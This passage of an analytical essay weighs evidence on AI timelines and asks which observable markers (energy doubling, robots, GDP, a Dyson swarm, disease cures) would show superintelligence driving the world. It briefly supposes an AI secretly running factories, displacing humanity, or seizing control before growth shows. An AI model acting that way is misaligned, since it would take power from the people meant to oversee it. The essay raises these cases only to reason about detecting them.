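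The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a path to superintelligence by the end of 2027, the year they considered most likely for AGI, though their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to roughly 75%. Their forecasts have also moved a lot. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small change in August, and a large one followed in November.

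Older forecasts missed by much more, and in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists dates from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066 and robots to fold laundry as well as people in 2021. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. The researchers were about 40 years too pessimistic about mathematics and at least five years too optimistic about laundry. If forecasters still make this kind of mistake, superintelligence could arrive sooner than they expect and full automation later.

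The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven maths problems with a million-dollar prize each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. An AI solution to one problem can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but it counts in favour of the higher forecasts.

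No forecaster has a track record on what happens after full automation, because it has never happened. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage when forecasting AI, the distant future or unprecedented events. Forecasts about an economy under rapid AI progress can be scored only if that progress occurs. The first useful test may be METR's question about whether AI progress will triple in speed before 2029, but even that would give little evidence about how fast factories can follow.

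## What would show that superintelligence is driving the world?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when a superintelligent world will arrive, and they could keep disagreeing even after it does. A company might announce a superintelligence that has changed nothing outside its own data centres, while another superintelligence secretly runs half the world's factories. People would have to judge by visible effects, so forecasters propose markers such as settled planets, the end of disease and ageing, and material abundance.

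Four questions help to tell a good marker from a bad one:

- Could people achieve it anyway, with ordinary AI?
- How long after superintelligence arrived would it appear?
- Does it depend on what those in control want?
- Can anyone measure it?

The wording of a marker matters too. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* warns against degenerate solutions, which satisfy the words of a test but not its purpose. In 1984, a simple program called Racter met the seemingly demanding test "A computer writes a published book", with passages about a jackal skipping "happily and sloppily". The end of human disease has a much worse degenerate solution, since human extinction would also achieve it.

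### How much a marker should change someone's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) / P(observation, if the claim is false)

Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a superintelligence took over running the world economy five years ago. (All the numbers here are invented.) She then learns that the world's energy output has doubled within two years. She thinks there was a 30% chance of seeing this by now if the takeover happened, and a 1% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 30, so her odds rise to 30 to 4, a probability of about 88%.

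If energy output hadn't doubled, the ratio would be 70/99, or 0.71, and her estimate would fall only from 20% to 15%. The absence of a marker can therefore be weak evidence even when its presence would be very strong evidence.

An achievement is a weak marker of superintelligence driving the world if people could easily manage it with ordinary AI, because it would then be likely without superintelligence. It is also a weaker marker if it would take a long time to achieve or if the ruler doesn't care about the goal, because it would then be less likely even with superintelligence.

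She can't simply multiply the ratios for several markers. A jump in the number of robots in the same two years would add little evidence, because robots need power stations and the two would tend to rise together.

### The popular markers

| Marker | Could people do it with ordinary AI? | Likely wait after superintelligence and full automation | Does it depend on what those in control want? | Can anyone measure it? |
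|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed Moon base | Yes, NASA plans one by 2032 | None | Yes | Easily |
| Dyson swarm | Almost certainly not this century | Decades | Yes, though one determined group could be enough | Easily |
| Treatments for nearly all diseases | Perhaps, over many decades | One to three decades | Very much | Roughly, since people disagree about what counts as a disease |
| End of ageing | Nobody knows | At least a decade to prove, after someone invents the treatment | Very much | Slowly |
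| Abundance for everyone | Yes, after about 80 years of 3% growth, if people share it | About a decade | Very much | Yes, if the definition lists goods |

A Dyson swarm would be the most convincing sign that superintelligence is driving the world, because nobody has another explanation for how one could be built. It would also be the least useful sign, because anyone who waited for it would learn of superintelligence decades late. A Moon base would appear early but would be almost no evidence of superintelligence.

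The other markers are stronger evidence if they have deadlines. Abundance in 2040 would be evidence of superintelligence, because a tenfold rise in output by then would take growth of about 18% a year. Ordinary growth could make everyone rich by about 2110 without it.

### Power and kindness

The medical and material markers depend both on a system being capable enough to end disease or poverty and on whoever controls it wanting to. An AI that had displaced humanity might settle the solar system without curing anyone, and a small group of owners might cure only themselves and not share the machines.

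Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a superintelligence that served people would have an 80% chance of ending most disease within 30 years, and an indifferent one would have a 2% chance. If most disease did end in that time, the evidence would favour the first over the second by 40 to 1. It would be evidence that the system served people as much as evidence of its abilities.

Space settlement wouldn't show that people were benefiting from superintelligence. If construction around Mercury were rapid while hospitals on Earth stayed as they were, that would be strong evidence of superintelligence and a very bad sign for people. A humane government with a superintelligence, on the other hand, might leave Mercury alone for centuries, so an empty solar system wouldn't rule out superintelligence even in the long run.

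The absence of any of these markers proves especially little in the early years, because construction and clinical trials take time. The next table continues the energy example, keeping the starting estimate at 20% and the chance of a doubling without superintelligence at 1%:

| Years since superintelligence may have taken over | Chance that energy would have doubled within two years by now, if it did | Observer's estimate if energy hasn't doubled |
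|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 30% | 15% |
| 15 | 80% | 5% |

If energy use hasn't risen after one year, an observer has learned nothing about whether superintelligence is driving the world. If energy use still hasn't risen after fifteen years, she should seriously doubt that superintelligence is in charge, but she can't rule it out, because those in control may not have wanted more energy.

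### Why GDP is a poor marker

GDP is an obvious alternative, because governments already publish it and economists define explosive growth by it. But real GDP growth is an average of how fast the output of each good is growing, weighted by the share of spending that goes to it:

*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …

Suppose the output of machine-made goods doubles every year, a continuous growth rate of 69%, while the output of everything else grows by 1%. If people spend half their money on machine-made goods, GDP grows by 35% a year. If those goods become so cheap that people spend only 3% of their money on them, GDP grows by 3% a year, the same as today, although factories still double their output every year.

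*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) argues that better statistics cannot fix this problem. In its example, an economy makes only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, but GDP growth falls towards 1% as they spend more of their money on concerts. If the quartets later disappear, GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented them, even though people eat as much either way.

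Trammell accepts that countries and centuries with higher GDP are almost always better to live in. These comparisons work because the richer one can afford more of the same goods. They don't show that a future with faster GDP growth would be more prosperous or more advanced than one with slower growth. Trammell thinks that once robots can copy themselves, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

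The first case is less likely while an industrial explosion is under way. GDP includes new machines, so if people were spending half their income on building more of them, the machines would have a large weight in GDP, which would probably soar. Growth could slow later, when people had enough machines and spent their money on beach houses and human nurses.

Other problems could hide AI's effects sooner. The newsletter Import AI reports an estimate that the AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. Revenue grew only moderately, because the price of any given level of ability fell almost as fast as output rose. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) describes a model economy in which more productive automation lowers total production. Falling GDP therefore wouldn't prove that automation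 had stalled, although the model is a counterexample rather than a forecast.

GDP can also rise too late to be a useful sign. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo notes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output stayed roughly on its ancient trend until around 1850. He argues that AI could likewise settle who controls the future before it speeds up the economy, since winning a political struggle may take less time than building factories. Kokotajlo agrees that one historical parallel can't show how likely this is, but it does show that control can shift before growth speeds up.

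Even a very high GDP wouldn't show which technologies existed. Epoch AI asks whether people would have spread to the stars, or be able to upload their brains, if world GDP rose a hundredfold, and nobody could answer either question from the GDP figure. People could learn little from world growth of 3% a year, but growth of 30% would be strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened, because the world economy has never grown that fast.

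### Signs that could come earlier

Some physical measurements could change years before anyone finished a Dyson swarm or ended ageing:

| Sign | Late 2026 | A striking change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of world energy output | About 35 years | Under five years | Power stations are slow to build |
| Working humanoid robots | Tens of thousands at most | Tens of millions | Owners may buy robots that do little |
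| Output that would survive without people | None in any major sector | Any at all | Nobody wants to run the experiment |
| Delay between discovery and use | Often a decade or more in medicine | A year or two across many fields | People learn of long delays only afterwards |

One sign would be a doubling of world energy use within a few years, since it now grows by roughly 2% a year. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so even a tenfold increase in their use would add less than 14% to electricity demand. Doubling total energy use that quickly would take a much broader expansion. The test is weaker for a single country, because China roughly tripled its electricity output between 2000 and 2010 without superintelligence. It would also fail to detect a superintelligence that did little physical work.

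The number of robots should rise sooner than energy output, since there are so few robots now. *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a checklist that Thompson (2024) keeps up to date, reports that China had registered more than 28,000 humanoids by May 2026. Tesla has started a production line in California with a planned capacity of about a million robots a year, but expects to make only hundreds or a few thousand by the end of 2026. Paid hours of robot work would be a better measure than the number of robots, because they would exclude idle demonstration models.

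The number of people needed to make a robot is just as important. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, has opened a production line for humanoid robots where machines do more than 80% of the core processes. That is progress towards an industrial explosion, but people still do the rest, along with most of the work in the mining and power generation that the line depends on.

**Working without people.** A sector reaches Cotra's threshold of adequacy when it can keep producing without people. According to Planned Obsolescence, no major sector has ever reached it. Modern farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machines, but the machines still can't run a farm alone. The first major sector to keep producing without people would therefore break with the past.

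The ability of industrial sites to run without people would be easy to miss, since no company would send its staff home to test for it. Strikes and holidays could provide a rough substitute, if someone recorded how long a mine, power station or chip factory kept running and repairing itself with nobody there. A week would show little, because many plants can already run unattended for a while, but a year that included breakdowns would be strong evidence.

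**From discovery to use.** A superintelligence that was driving the world would not only make discoveries but also get them into use. To measure the delay between the two, it would be fairer to take every important discovery from one year and count the share in use five years later than to look only at discoveries already in use, which would leave out the slow ones. In 2028, for example, every 2026 discovery already in use would have taken two years or less.

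Single cases can also mislead. Thompson records that in October 2026, a patient with a drug-resistant infection received bacteria-killing viruses that the company Radical Numerics had designed with AI. The treatment reached the patient quickly because US regulators make exceptions for people with no other options. Its speed is weak evidence of how long the next thousand treatments will take.

### Thompson's fifty indicators

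Thompson published the checklist in November 2024. It runs from AI that improves its own code to the use of every planet in the solar system. Writing the list in advance makes it harder to shift the standard later, and he gives dated evidence for each update. He also corrects mistakes, and in November 2026 he withdrew an entry that credited AI agents with finding an unknown Maya site, after learning that archaeologists had already mapped it.

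The most useful signs include a number, such as a billion autonomous humanoid robots in homes or 100 million operations by AI surgeons without human help. Ordinary AI would struggle to reach either quickly, and anyone could check the count.

Many of the other items do badly on the four questions. A national basic income and a ban on human drivers depend on politics, and a government could introduce either without superintelligence. Another item requires Earth's energy production and storage to exceed its consumption, which is already true because energy must be produced before it can be used. Faster-than-light travel is probably impossible, so a superintelligence might never complete the list.

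The middle grade, "partially achieved", is the biggest problem. A US executive order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science. Thompson counted the mission as progress on 20 indicators, including making another planet habitable and colonising one. He says the grade covers funded programmes and enabling work, and doesn't mean that an achievement is close. But governments announce such programmes with or without superintelligence, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

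A checklist can also miss large changes that happen after an indicator is ticked. Thompson marked both maths indicators as achieved in May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a famous 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and then stopped tracking mathematics. The checklist therefore doesn't show that hundreds more conjectures were solved afterwards.

Thompson also sets a low threshold for superintelligence, the level of a human expert in practically any field. He says an early form arrived in February 2026, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 50% on one exam and 90% on another. Second Thoughts calls such exams proxies. An AI passed the bar exam well before it could practise law, because the exam leaves out most of a lawyer's job. By Thompson's definition, superintelligence has existed for most of 2026 but has not yet transformed the physical economy.

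### Mathematics and the physical economy in late 2026

Mathematics has changed abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Damon Binder, posting as djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. On one day in October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

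The successes took more than one narrow technique. Only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through many cases. Most of the rest prove or disprove general statements.

Outside mathematics, the usual signs of a transformed economy are missing. HRD America reported US unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026. World energy output is still growing at an ordinary pace, and the world has far fewer humanoid robots than a medium-sized city has people.

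The contrast shows that AI can overtake the best human experts in a field without the rest of the economy changing much. A superintelligence in the narrow sense could therefore exist for some time before it showed up in the usual statistics.

The pattern seen in 2026 doesn't show how long the physical economy will take to follow. Cotra expects a fast transformation and Lee a slow one, but both expect machines to master thinking before the physical work of mines and factories. If both would have given this pattern a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, so it favours neither. Progress in robotics over the next few years should distinguish their views much better.

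Low unemployment is also weaker evidence than it looks. Second Thoughts points out that measures based on work become unreliable as AI takes over tasks, because jobs shift to what AI can't yet do. If AI takes over half of an accountant's tasks and she spends the time saved advising clients, she still counts as one employed accountant. Employment could stay high until machines can do nearly everything, then fall quickly.

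Progress has been uneven even among tasks that need only a computer. METR's *Q* (2026), an August note on how much discovery has accelerated, collected public records from several fields. Reports of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had six in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the strength of a leading chess program on fixed hardware.

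The usual explanation is that AI does best where answers are easy to check. That fits mathematics and software flaws but not chess programs, which are also easy to test. METR suggests other possible reasons, including how much money people spend on each problem, how well the problem suits language models, and whether companies keep their discoveries secret. Secrecy is especially plausible for algorithms that make AI itself more efficient. If secrecy is the explanation, the software feedback loop is running faster than the public record shows.

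The security data also give an early sign of the delay between discovering a flaw and using it. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so it is too soon to know whether exploitation will rise as much as disclosure.

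New mathematics may take longer to become useful. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use to process sound and images, but even for a trillion data points and ignoring overheads, it would save less than a trillionth of the work. Aaronson expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians have understood them, and notes that people could leave that work to AI too. If they did, and new products followed within a year or two, that would be better evidence of a superintelligent world than a few hundred more proofs.
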